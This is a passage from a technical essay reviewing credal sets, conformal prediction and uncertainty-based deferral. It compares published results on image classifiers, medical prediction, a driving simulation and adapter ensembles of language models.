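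Suppose a hospital wants a containment rate of 90% and has 99 calibration cases. It takes the 90th smallest of the 99 distances, say 0.15, so a new patient with an estimate of 0.80 gets an interval of 0.65 to 0.95. If the new patient comes from the same source as the others, that patient's distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it exceeds the 90th smallest is at most 10%. This is true however good or poor the model is, but a poor model has larger distances and therefore gets wider intervals.

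In this simple form, every interval extends 0.15 on either side of the estimate, except where it reaches 0 or 1, so maximin ranks patients exactly as scalar confidence does. Javanmardi and colleagues see it as a weakness that the intervals don't adapt, and suggest scaling the distance by the entropy of the prediction. With two possible answers, the width still depends only on the estimate, and the ranking of estimates above 50% doesn't change. Their other version starts from a network that outputs a second-order distribution, so two patients with the same estimate can have intervals of different widths.

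On ChaosNLI, Javanmardi and colleagues used 500 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits. For targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, the average containment rate matched or exceeded the target with all five distance measures. The size of the sets varied much more across the measures. For one sentence pair and a target of 80%, the set included between 8% and 34% of all possible distributions.

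In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) built credal sets that contained the true distribution about as often as intended, both on 3,000 CIFAR-10H photographs of aeroplanes, cars and birds and on 1,947 skin cases that doctors had rated as low, medium or high risk. They also converted each credal set into a list of possible labels. If the sets contain the true distribution 95% of the time and each list has a probability of at least 95% under every distribution in its set, the list includes the right label at least 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90% of the time.

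Such lists can be too long to be useful. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports results for a target of 90%:

| Dataset | Containment rate | Average labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 6.55 of 10 |
| ChaosNLI | 89% | 2.69 of 3 |

The sentence pairs kept an average of 2.69 labels, so at least 84% of them must have kept two or three. A system that deferred whenever more than one label remained would pass at least that share to a person. The figure for CIFAR-10 is more surprising, because people agree on most of the photographs.

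The number of annotators also matters, because the guarantee strictly covers only the observed shares, which are noisy estimates of the true shares when each case has few labels. Javanmardi and colleagues prove that a wider set also covers the true shares if the noise is bounded, but they have no general method for choosing the bound. In one artificial example with three classes and a target of 95%, the set contained every possible distribution when each case had one label, and only 6% of them when each case had 100.

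### A guarantee about the average case

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all patients. If 90% of patients have a common form of a disease and 10% have a rare one, intervals that are always right for the common form and always wrong for the rare one still have a containment rate of 90%. Caprio and colleagues cite a proof by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman that, with a finite number of cases, a guarantee of this kind can't hold for each patient.

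Deferral makes the problem worse because it selects which patients the system answers for. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 intervals miss the true probability, and that the system answers only for the 400 patients whose lower probability is above 0.75. Intervals that are too high are the most likely to pass this test. In the worst case, all 100 misses are among these 400 patients, so the containment rate is 75% for them, compared with 90% overall. A hospital should therefore also measure the rate for these patients alone.

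The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the hospital starts to treat patients from another region, and 40% of their distances exceed 0.15. The containment rate for them falls to 60%, but with the simple method their intervals are no wider than anyone else's. The system therefore isn't prompted to defer more often for these patients, even though a doctor's judgement may be most valuable for them. The hospital can recalibrate, but only after someone notices that the patients have changed and several doctors label a new set of cases from the region.

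## Tests on classifiers and under distribution shift

Researchers tested sets of probabilities on simple classifiers long before they tried them on neural networks. Marco Zaffalon's naive credal classifier of 2002 extends a standard method called naive Bayes. In medical diagnosis, for example, naive Bayes assumes that a patient's symptoms are independent given the disease. It estimates how common each symptom is among patients with and without the disease, then multiplies these frequencies. The credal version replaces each frequency with an interval from Walley's model (Carranza Alarcón and Destercke, 2022, *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities*).

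Suppose a hospital's records show a fever in eight of ten patients with a disease and two of ten without it. If half of all patients have the disease, naive Bayes gives a new patient with a fever an 80% chance of having it. With s = 2, the frequency of fever lies between 8/12 and 10/12 among patients with the disease and between 2/12 and 4/12 among the others, so the new patient's chance lies between 8/(8 + 4), or 67%, and 10/(10 + 2), or 83%. With ten times as many records, it lies between 78% and 80%. If nobody in the records had a certain symptom, the interval for a patient who has it runs from 0% to 100%.

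### Scoring an answer that names several diseases

A credal classifier sometimes names several diseases because it can't rule any of them out, and ordinary accuracy has no score for such an answer. Discounted accuracy gives 1/n points to an answer that names n diseases including the right one, and 0 to an answer that leaves it out. If there are two possible diseases, naming both scores 0.5, which is no better than the average score from picking one by coin toss.

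In 2012, Zaffalon, Giorgio Corani and Denis Mauá proposed utility-discounted accuracy, which applies a utility function u to the discounted accuracy x, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Naming both diseases now scores u(0.5), while the coin toss still averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The longer answer does better only if u(0.5) is above 0.5, which means that the evaluator prefers a certain half point to an even chance of one point or nothing. That preference is aversion to risk. Two functions are in common use:

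u₆₅(x) = 1.6x − 0.6x² and u₈₀(x) = 2.2x − 1.2x².

| Diseases named, including the right one | Discounted accuracy | u₆₅ | u₈₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The doctor's ability to choose between the two names can also justify extra credit. If a doctor who receives them can pick the right one 80% of the time, the answer is worth 0.8 even to an evaluator who is indifferent to risk. The hospital should then measure the doctor's ability instead of choosing a utility function.

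A system with a single probability can earn the extra credit too. If only two diseases are possible and the likelier one has probability p, naming it scores p on average under u₆₅ and naming both scores 0.65. The system should name both when p is below 0.65, which is Chow's rule with abstention worth 0.65. A credal classifier has to beat a naive Bayes classifier that uses this threshold before we can conclude that sets of probabilities help.

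### Abstaining when data are scarce

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke ran a comparison of this kind on multi-label problems, in which one case can have several labels, such as a song that is both sad and calm. For each label, their credal system answers "yes" or "no" only if the whole probability interval lies on one side of 0.5. They call this sceptical inference because the system accepts only conclusions that hold under every distribution in the set.

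They compared it with two rules that use a single probability p. With a rejection threshold, the system abstains if p is within γ of 0.5. Partial abstention adds a penalty c for each label left open, and in its simplest form the system abstains if both p and 1 − p exceed c. The two rules are identical when γ = 0.5 − c, so their similar results aren't surprising.

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke varied the share of the data used for training, mostly from 10% to 90%, on six datasets. With little data, the sceptical system abstained more often and made fewer mistakes on the labels it decided. As the data grew, its error rate generally approached that of an ordinary classifier that answers everything. The two rival rules didn't follow this pattern, and with one type of classifier they abstained more as the data grew. The researchers conclude that it is better to model uncertainty with a set of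 distributions than with a single one.

Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the main charts compare error rates without holding coverage equal. The sceptical system may have made fewer mistakes simply because it abstained more. A fairer test would adjust γ at each training size until both systems decided the same share of labels.

The rival classifiers were also at a disadvantage in the naive Bayes tests, because they used raw frequencies without a prior. Suppose the records contain one patient with the disease, who had a fever, and one without it, who didn't. Raw frequencies give the next patient with a fever a 100% chance of having the disease, so no rejection threshold would make the system abstain. The credal classifier with s = 2 gives an interval from 33% to 100% and abstains. But with a uniform prior on each frequency, the chance would be 67%, and a system with γ = 0.25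 would abstain too.

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke also damaged the training labels. When they deleted labels or replaced them at random, the rejection threshold failed to pick out the hard cases, even with γ at 0.45. When they reversed labels, the two approaches behaved similarly. In a dataset of 593 songs with 80% of the labels missing, a sceptical system with s = 0.5 still decided about 80% of the labels and made about 5% more correct predictions than the precise version. The suitable s varied by dataset, and one with 174 possible labels needed a much larger value than the others.

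### Six measures of disagreement

Comparisons between neural networks are hard to interpret if each method trains its own networks, because better predictions can look like a better representation of uncertainty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, avoided this problem by representing the same predictions both as a second-order distribution with equal weights and as a credal set, using the box described earlier. They took the predictions from six types of model: an ensemble of five separately trained networks, three less computationally demanding kinds of ensemble with four members each, and two approximate Bayesian methods that draw ten predictions from one network.

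To rank cases, they reduced each representation to a single number in three ways. The last two columns of the table show these measures for two patients, calculated from three networks' probabilities that the proposed diagnosis is right.

| Measure | Applies to | What it calculates | 0.65, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Distribution | Entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy | 0.07 | 0.04 |
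| Label-wise variance | Distribution | Sum of the variances for each class | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Wasserstein distance | Distribution | Total distance from the most central prediction | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Entropy difference | Credal set | Highest entropy in the set minus the lowest | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Generalized Hartley | Credal set | Probability left undecided among groups of classes, with larger groups counting more | 0.30 | 0.30 |
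| Maximum mean imprecision | Credal set | Widest interval for any class or group of classes | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The networks' predictions are equally far apart for both patients, but the entropy difference is about ten times smaller for the second, whose predictions are near 50%, where entropy is nearly flat. The diagnosis is much more likely to be wrong for the second patient, yet a system that ranked cases by entropy difference would send the first patient to the doctor.

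Generalized Hartley and maximum mean imprecision both equal the interval width when there are two classes, but can differ when there are more. In the earlier box with three diseases, the intervals are 0.65 to 0.95 for A, 0.03 to 0.30 for B and 0.02 to 0.15 for C. The set leaves a weight of 0.17 undecided between A and B, 0.03 between A and C, and 0.10 among all three. Generalized Hartley multiplies each weight by the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes in the group, which is 1 for a pair and about 1.58 for three, so it equals 0.17 + 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.36. Maximum mean imprecision is 0.30, the width of the interval for A. Computing generalized Hartley requires going through every group of classes, which is impractical when there are many classes.

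The Wasserstein distance is similar to these measures. With three networks and two classes, it always equals the interval width, which is the gap between the lowest and highest predictions. With more networks, it also depends on the predictions in between.

### The same predictions as a distribution and as a set

Wang and colleagues ran 14 benchmarks, training every type of model ten times for each dataset. Six benchmarks used the area under the accuracy-rejection curve to test selective prediction. The other eight used AUROC to test out-of-distribution detection, which is how well a score separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. The table gives averages over all six types of model for four of the benchmarks. In the second of these, the models learned from images of lymph node tissue from three hospitals and were tested on images from two others with different scanners.

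| Measure | CIFAR-10, area | Tissue from other hospitals, area | CIFAR-10 or house numbers, AUROC | Clean or corrupted ship photographs, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.9807 | 0.9637 | 0.766 | 0.825 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.9815 | 0.9669 | 0.769 | 0.830 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.9823 | 0.9683 | 0.817 | 0.851 |
| Entropy difference | 0.9764 | 0.9613 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Generalized Hartley | 0.9822 | 0.9680 | 0.830 | 0.856 |
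| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.9819 | 0.9680 | 0.804 | 0.846 |

For selective prediction, the Wasserstein distance had the highest average score in all six benchmarks, sometimes tied with a credal measure. Its lead was tiny. On the tissue images it was 0.0003, or about three more correct answers in every 10,000, averaged over all levels of coverage. Wang and colleagues note that different measures often reject similar cases because they all rank the same predictions, and that the models were already accurate without rejecting any cases.

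The differences were larger for unfamiliar pictures. Generalized Hartley had the highest AUROC in seven of the eight benchmarks, and in the four main ones it beat the Wasserstein distance by 0.003 to 0.013. Entropy difference came last in all six tests of selective prediction, but it was the best measure when models trained on pictures of clothes had to recognize CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar. Neither sets nor distributions did best in every test.

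The choice of measure mattered more than the choice between a set and a distribution. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the best credal measure beat the worst credal measure by 0.051 but beat the best distribution measure by only 0.013. The type of model mattered even more. On the corrupted ship photographs, generalized Hartley scored 0.91 with one of the ensembles that need less compute and 0.73 with one of the Bayesian methods. A designer would gain more from better models than from switching between a distribution and a set built from the same predictions.

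### The missing baseline

Wang and colleagues did not include ordinary scalar confidence (maximum probability), which is the probability that the averaged prediction gives to the chosen class. None of their six measures can replace it because, like interval width, all six are zero when the networks agree perfectly, even if they agree that a diagnosis has only a 51% chance of being right.

The study therefore compares ways of measuring disagreement, and can't show whether any of them would improve a system that already uses a confidence threshold. It also leaves out the lower probability of the chosen class, which is the score that maximin uses, so it can't show whether that score would do better than maximum probability on real cases. That is the comparison a designer most needs.

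Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, compare disagreement with maximum probability, although they test no credal sets. Disagreement, measured by mutual information, was better at identifying unfamiliar inputs. For a network trained on pictures of clothes and tested on Japanese characters, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.724 and maximum probability had 0.665. For a network trained on adult intensive-care patients and tested on newborns, the figures were 0.802 and 0.688.

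### Which scalar to use

Toure and Stephens also tested ten scores for deciding when to defer, using photographs of the retina. The task was to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 to 3, where grades 2 and 3 need treatment. They measured the share of patients with these critical grades whom the system classified as safe, counting only patients whose cases it decided itself, and summarized this share over all levels of coverage.

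The paper's own score for a grade is the variance of the sampled predictions divided by twice their mean. A given variance therefore counts ten times as much for a grade with an average probability of 6% as for one with 60%. The scores for all grades add up to approximately the mutual information, so each can be read as that grade's share of the total disagreement. The version that worked best for deferral used the higher of the scores for grades 2 and 3.

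| Score | Area for missed critical grades (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.639 |
| Entropy | 0.604 |
| Higher variance of the two critical grades | 0.606 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 |
| Higher score of the two critical grades | 0.285 |

A credal method compared with only one of these scalars could thus look good or bad depending on which one was chosen. Maximum probability is a weak baseline here because it ignores which mistakes are dangerous. Suppose one patient has a 55% chance of grade 0 and a 45% chance of grade 1, while another has an 85% chance of grade 0 and a 15% chance of grade 3. Deferring when maximum probability is low would send the first patient to the doctor rather than the second, although only the second might go blind. Chow's approach would weigh each possible mistake by its penalty. This requires the probability of a critical grade, which was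 not among the ten scores.

The measure may also favour the winning score. If the system correctly identifies 60 of 100 critical patients and then defers on 20 of those 60, the share it misses rises from 40% to 50% (40 of the remaining 80), even though deferring did those 20 patients no harm. Dividing by the mean lowers the score of patients with a high probability of a critical grade, so the system defers on fewer of the critical patients it identifies correctly, which could explain part of the improvement.

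The ranking also depended on how Toure and Stephens obtained the predictions. The figures above come from a Bayesian network. When they instead used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network for each prediction, the score of the measure that had ranked first rose to 0.419, almost as high as the 0.425 for mutual information. The best score with dropout was 0.197, for a measure that counts disagreement only when the predictions shift probability between a safe and a critical grade. That measure also came first with an ensemble of five networks.

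In a separate experiment, they replaced up to half of the training labels at random, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty. In Bayesian networks trained from scratch, the epistemic scores changed proportionally less than 5% as much as aleatoric uncertainty did. When they froze a pretrained network and added a Bayesian final layer, the figure was between 74% and 197%. A hospital that uses this second method because it needs less computation could mistake noisy records for the model's lack of experience.

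### Intervals from nearby cases

CreWare, the method that Löhr and colleagues developed for risk-averse decisions, is meant to give unfamiliar cases wider intervals. It uses a single trained network, which converts each case into a list of numbers before predicting. Similar cases get similar lists. CreWare stores the lists for the training cases, finds the 200 nearest to a new case's list, and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. It then adds up the weights for each class to get a virtual count. The credal set contains every distribution that fits these counts nearly as well as the best one, as judged by the usual cut-off α.

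Suppose the weights add up to 5, with 4 from patients with disease A. The estimate for A is 80%, and with α at 0.15 the interval runs from 37% to 99%, as it did for the second patient with five earlier cases. If the neighbours are so distant that their weights add up to only 0.5, with 0.4 from patients with disease A, the estimate is still 80%. But the interval runs from less than 1% to nearly 100%, so a maximin system would defer.

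Löhr and colleagues trained networks on pictures of blood cells and then corrupted the test pictures at five levels of severity. As accuracy fell, CreWare's sets grew substantially, while those of six older credal methods grew only slightly. This growth is an advantage over the simple conformal method, which gives patients from a new region intervals of the same width as everyone else's.

CreWare also had the highest AUROC for separating familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones:

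| Training pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Box around an ensemble | Best of the six older methods | CreWare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Blood cells | Skin | 0.637 | 0.788 | 0.962 |
| Blood cells | Retinas | 0.067 | 0.337 | 0.995 |
| Blood cells | Breast scans | 0.025 | 0.095 | 0.983 |

The last two rows are surprising, since an AUROC of 0.025 means that in 97.5% of pairs, the ensemble's set indicated more uncertainty about a blood cell than about a breast scan. The measure may explain part of the failure, because Löhr and colleagues used entropy difference, which shrinks as a set moves towards equal probabilities. They repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with average interval width, and CreWare still came first.

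These tests compared CreWare only with other credal methods. CreWare's total weight is a single number that falls as a case becomes less familiar, so a system could defer whenever that number is low, without building a credal set. The improvement may therefore come from comparing new cases with the training data, which is a better source of information that a Bayesian could also use.

### Avoiding heavy losses

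Löhr and colleagues then used the sets to make predictions, combining maximin with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases. On corrupted pictures of tissue, they measured log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class. With this rule, CreWare matched or beat the other methods on the worst 1%, 5% and 20% of losses. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs on clean pictures and lower on badly corrupted ones.

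Log-loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the result. A system that gave each of the nine tissue types a probability of 1/9 would have a log-loss of about 2.2 in every case. It would do well on the worst cases but be useless to a doctor. CreWare's predictions approach these equal probabilities as α approaches 0. Under the Brier score, which has an upper limit, CreWare's advantage did not grow much as the corruption increased.

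The researchers also set α to 1, which removes the set and leaves only the best estimate from the nearby cases. The losses then rose more and more steeply as the corruption increased. This test separates the effect of the set from that of the nearby cases. But the estimate had no prior, so it gave a probability of zero to any class absent from the nearby cases, which even a weak prior would have prevented.

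A test in a simulated hospital assigns a numerical loss to each decision. Sending home a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has a loss of 20, while intensive care has a loss of 2 for a patient with sepsis and 8 for a healthy one. Some septic patients have unusual symptoms, and the training data contained only about six of them. A network that minimized expected loss had an average loss of 1.63 per patient, but 10.2 in the worst cases. CreWare with its cautious rule had a higher average, 1.97, but lowered the worst-case figure to 6.7. Applying the same rule to the network's single probabilities, or to the box around an ensemble, also lowered the worst-case figure, but the average loss was roughly three times as high because nearly everyone went to intensive care.

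With 30 unusual septic patients in the training data, CreWare's advantage over the ensemble disappeared. The worst-case figures were 6.49 for CreWare and 6.36 for the ensemble with the same rule. The network that minimized expected cost improved to 7.4.

### The car that never crashes

One experiment simulates a car that has to reach a destination on a grid. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash. A car taking this route crashes on about 27% of drives and earns an average reward of 20.4. A 26-step detour is always safe and earns 14. Before driving, an agent sees records of *k* past crossings of each hazardous cell, with *k* ranging from 1 to 50, and uses them to plan its route.

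Löhr and colleagues compared three agents. The first used the observed crash rate and maximized the average reward, so it nearly always took the short route. The second also used the observed crash rate but considered only the worst tenth of outcomes. It took the short route when it had observed too few crossings to estimate the danger reliably. The third, a credal agent, considered the worst tenth of outcomes under the worst distribution in its set, with α at 0.15, and did not crash at any value of *k*.

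The cautious agent without a set fails because it treats a cell with no recorded crashes as perfectly safe. A Bayesian would not do that. With a uniform prior, the estimated risk after *k* safe crossings is 1/(*k* + 2):

| Safe crossings | Observed rate | Uniform prior | Upper probability, α = 0.15 | Upper probability, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 85% | 5% |
| 8 | 0% | 10% | 21% | 0.6% |
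| 20 | 0% | 4.5% | 9% | 0.3% |

An agent with this prior that considers only the worst tenth of outcomes prefers the detour as long as the estimated risk of each hazardous cell is above about 2%. This threshold allows for the slight risk that the prior also assigns to the detour. The agent would therefore take the detour for at least the first 49 crossings, even if every one had been safe. By then, a real risk of 10% would almost certainly have produced recorded crashes, which would keep the agent on the detour. A single probability per cell is thus enough to match the credal agent's safety in this task. Both agents give up an average of 6.4 points per drive because they are averse to bad outcomes, and they do so even when they know the risk exactly.

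The credal agent's safety also depends on α. With α at 0.95, the value Löhr and colleagues used to detect unfamiliar pictures, the agent would take the short route after four safe crossings of each cell. A Bayesian with a strong prior belief that crashes are rare would make the same mistake. Löhr and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Rigter and others that handles both kinds of caution with a second-order distribution, but did not include it in the driving test.

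## Tests on language models

A classifier picks from a fixed list, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways. If one network answers "special meals", another "Special meals" and a third "They make special meals", the answers mean the same thing but begin differently. Anyone who builds a credal set from a language model has to choose whether to assign probabilities to words or to meanings.

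Manchingal and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For each model they trained five adapters, add-on networks that leave the model's own weights unchanged. The adapters differed in size, learning rate, the parts of the model they adjusted and the sample of training examples they saw. Each answer's interval runs from the lowest to the highest probability the adapters gave it. The model then applies interval dominance, committing to an answer if only one remains and otherwise returning all the remaining answers.

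### First words and meanings

Token-level commitment applies the rule to the first token (a word or part of a word) of a language model's answer. It suits multiple-choice questions, where the first token is the letter of an option. The three models committed on 73% to 91% of such questions, and 89% to 98% of those committed answers were right.

Written answers are harder. In one example, Llama read a passage about the festival of Diwali and had to say what families make for the event. The recorded answer was "special holiday meals". The five adapters gave the likeliest first tokens these probabilities:

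| First token | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| special | 0.029 | 0.938 |
| Special | 0.013 | 0.847 |
| food | 0.005 | 0.044 |
| They | 0.000 | 0.037 |

The largest value in the "lowest" column is 0.029. All four tokens have upper probabilities above that, so the rule excludes none of them and the model doesn't commit to a token.

In meaning-level commitment, the program first writes out the most likely complete answers. In this case there were nine, or five when it ignored capitals, punctuation and articles. The program then prompts every adapter with the question of whether two answers mean the same thing, and merges them only if all five answer yes. All the answers merged into one meaning, and the adapters gave it probabilities from 0.776 to 0.872.

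The rest of each adapter's probability, between 0.128 and 0.224, is on answers the search never wrote out. Those answers could mean anything, so the method adds the whole unwritten share to the upper probability of every meaning. It also requires the leading meaning's lower probability to be at least the largest unwritten share. Here that lower probability is 0.776, well above 0.224, and the model commits to the right answer.

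The unwritten share can also keep the model from committing to one meaning. Suppose the search finds two meanings, and the least favourable adapter gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.20, leaving 0.35 unwritten. The first meaning is far ahead on the written answers alone, but the second could have a probability of up to 0.55, so the model returns both.

In this example, the rival's upper probability is exactly 1 minus the leader's lower probability. It can't be higher than that with any number of meanings, so the model always commits when the leader's lower probability is above 0.5, and seldom commits otherwise. On 2,250 test questions, the rule made the same decision as a threshold of 0.5 on the lower probability in all but nine cases. In practice, then, the rule has a fixed threshold, which suits a penalty of 1 point per mistake. A system could equally compare the lower probability with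 any other threshold.

### The same adapters averaged

On TriviaQA with a supporting passage, the credal method raised Gemma's selective accuracy at 80% coverage to 0.915, from 0.710 for the unmodified model. A Bayesian method that used only one of the adapters reached 0.900, so most of the gain came from training on the task. A better control averages the predictions of the same five adapters and ranks the questions by the entropy of the average or by mutual information.

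The table gives selective accuracy at 80% coverage, first for the credal score and then for the better of the two averaged scores. CoQA consists of conversational questions about a passage. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice science tests.

| Questions | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.850, 0.845 | 0.845, 0.840 | 0.825, 0.790 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.915, 0.920 | 0.920, 0.940 | 0.860, 0.905 |
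| TriviaQA without passage | 0.845, 0.835 | 0.865, 0.850 | 0.620, 0.660 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.998, 0.995 | 0.980, 0.968 | 0.980, 0.978 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.953, 0.950 | 0.890, 0.853 | 0.938, 0.940 |

CoQA and TriviaQA had 250 questions each, so 80% coverage means 200 answers and a difference of 0.005 is one answer. For Gemma, the credal score was ahead by one answer on CoQA and behind by one on TriviaQA with the passage. It was ahead in ten of the fifteen comparisons. Its largest lead was 15 answers out of 400, for Llama on ARC-Challenge. Its largest deficits were nine and eight answers out of 200, for Qwen on the two versions of TriviaQA.

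Both scores ranked the same answers, but they used different information. On written answers, the averaged scores looked only at the first token, while the credal score used meanings. A gain could therefore come from the grouping by meaning instead of from the set. Manchingal and colleagues also tested the lower probability of the first token, which helps to separate the two. These are the AUROCs for Gemma on TriviaQA:

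| Score | Own mistakes, with passage | Own mistakes, without passage | Corrupted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average, first token | 0.847 | 0.777 | 0.683 |
| Mutual information, first token | 0.787 | 0.706 | 0.723 |
| Lower probability of the first token | 0.744 | 0.706 | 0.888 |
| Lower probability of the meaning | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.882 |

The lower probability of the first token was clearly worse than the entropy of the average at finding the model's own mistakes. Grouping answers by meaning made the lower probability slightly better than that entropy, but an average can use the same grouping. In the Diwali example, the adapters' average probability for the meaning was 0.817, close to the lower probability of 0.776. The fairest control, ranking questions by that average, is missing.

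The results were different for corrupted passages. The researchers replaced the passage with one that didn't support the answer, then used the score to tell these cases from intact ones. The lower probability was by far the best score on this test, with or without the grouping. The average interval width, taken from the same credal set, scored only 0.667, so the benefit came from using the lower probability and not from having a credal set as such.

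That result was also unusual. The researchers ran the corruption test on CoQA and TriviaQA with all three models, and in the other five combinations mutual information beat the lower probability of the first token. The lower probability of the meaning did better, beating both averaged scores in four of the six combinations, though two of those leads were about 0.02 and one was 0.004. With Qwen it lost on both datasets, by 0.045 on TriviaQA.

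A smaller test from October 2026 also found no advantage in using intervals to rank cases by uncertainty. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* describes a small language model that gives each class an interval. On 1,514 of the sentence pairs in ChaosNLI, the uncertainty behind these intervals had a rank correlation of 0.346 with disagreement among human annotators, compared with 0.390 for plain entropy.

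### Turning lower probabilities into payoffs

Manchingal and colleagues tried several thresholds on the lower probability, so their results can be used to check whether these intervals convert directly into payoffs. The table shows Gemma's results on CoQA, with the running payoffs in the last column.

| Lower probability needed | Questions answered | Accuracy | Payoff per question |
|---|---|---|---|
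| None | 100% | 78% | 0.12 |
| 0.33 | 56% | 94% | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 47% | 96% | 0.39 |
| 0.67 | 31% | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 18% | 100% | 0.18 |

Under these payoffs, maximin requires a lower probability of at least 0.75 to answer, a threshold that would probably score between 0.18 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.33 scored higher, although it would normally suit a penalty of half a point. The lower probability is too pessimistic here because it is the smallest of five figures and because it leaves out unwritten answers, some of which must be rewordings of the right answer.

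On TriviaQA with the passage, this pessimism made the rule almost useless. Gemma's best answer was right 83% of the time, so answering every question would have scored 0.32 per question. But the unwritten share averaged 78%, partly because the adapters formatted their answers differently, and Gemma committed on only three of the 250 questions, scoring 0.01 per question. If the system had ranked the questions by the same lower probability and answered the top 80%, it would have scored 0.53. The lower probabilities ranked the questions well but were far too low, so an operator would have to tune the threshold on cases with known answers, as with a variance.

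The intervals were more accurate on multiple-choice questions, where all the possible answers are listed. Manchingal and colleagues grouped the questions by the midpoint of the interval, and in 24 of 30 groups the accuracy lay between the average lower and upper probabilities. Most groups could easily meet this standard because their intervals were 0.40 to 0.48 wide on average. The most confident group in each test held most of the questions, and its interval was only 0.02 to 0.04 wide. In four of the six tests, that group's accuracy fell below the interval, but never by more than about two percentage points.

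### When the passage is wrong

The strongest result for deferral is that the models committed far less often when the passage no longer supported an answer. On CoQA, Gemma went from committing on 47.6% of questions to 3.6%, Llama from 40.4% to 3.6% and Qwen from 30.8% to 7.6%. This was mainly due to a rise in the unwritten share, which on Gemma went from 42% to 83% because the adapters spread their probability over many different answers. The few remaining commitments were mostly wrong, with only three of Gemma's nine correct.

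An ordinary threshold on the averaged adapters did nearly as well as the credal rule. Manchingal and colleagues set the threshold so that both methods answered the same number of questions when the passages were intact. When the passages were corrupted, the threshold method answered at most 8% of the questions. The credal rule reduced this share further on Gemma and Llama, by more than half on Gemma, but most of the fall came from using five adapters.

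Including the unwritten share in the bounds made little difference to Gemma's payoff on intact passages. Leaving it out raised commitment on CoQA from 47.6% to 60.8% and lowered accuracy from 96% to 91%. The running payoffs come to 0.40 per question with the unwritten share and 0.39 without it. Any worthwhile benefit from counting it would therefore have to come from cases like the corrupted passages.

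A person who takes over such a case would also want to know what is wrong with the evidence. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) proposes a way to record this for systems that look up documents before answering. Each retrieved passage gives some weight to each candidate answer. An irrelevant passage leaves most of its weight unassigned, while two passages that strongly support different answers produce a conflict. A plain probability interval would be wide in both cases, but with this record the system could ask the person to find more documents in the first case and to judge between the two passages in the second.

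### Shared refusals and shared mistakes

Agreement among the adapters can also mislead about which requests need attention. Manchingal and colleagues gave the models 250 harmful requests and 250 ordinary ones. Gemma committed on 97.2% of the harmful requests and 38.4% of the ordinary ones, with average lower probabilities of 0.93 and 0.32. The pattern was weaker in the other two models. The committed replies to harmful requests were refusals, which the original models had learned so thoroughly that every adapter began its reply the same way.

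Refusing the harmful requests was right, but an operator who wants people to review such requests would need a separate detector to find them. A system that defers when its lower probability is low would send reviewers many harmless requests and almost no harmful ones. A system that defers when ordinary entropy is high would do the same, since entropy was also lower on the harmful requests.

The adapters can share mistakes in the same way, because all five adjust the same underlying model. A false statement that the model learned in its original training can survive in every adapter. On TriviaQA without passages, Gemma committed on 114 questions, and four or five of its answers were wrong even though all five adapters strongly favoured them. Going from two adapters to five reduced Llama's token-level commitment on one set of CoQA questions from 39% to 27%, but adding adapters wouldn't necessarily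 reveal errors that they all inherit.

### Asking for two probabilities

Training adapters requires access to a model's weights, which the developers of the leading commercial models don't release. Users can still ask those models for a probability, but the replies are often poor. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which most stated confidences were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. When replies cluster like this, an operator has few thresholds to choose from. In tests on mathematics problems, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) counted 15 to 22 usable thresholds for three methods that rely on stated confidence. Stated confidence is also least reliable on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports tests of models that got only 16% to 29% of a set of ten-option questions right. The calibration error of their stated confidence was 0.29 to 0.58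 higher than that of their token probabilities.

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, prompted models for an interval instead. The prompt requests the lowest plausible probability for an answer and the highest defensible one. If the lower probabilities of all the candidate answers add up to more than 1, the program queries the model again. They also tried prompting the same model five times for ordinary probabilities and using the lowest and highest as the interval.

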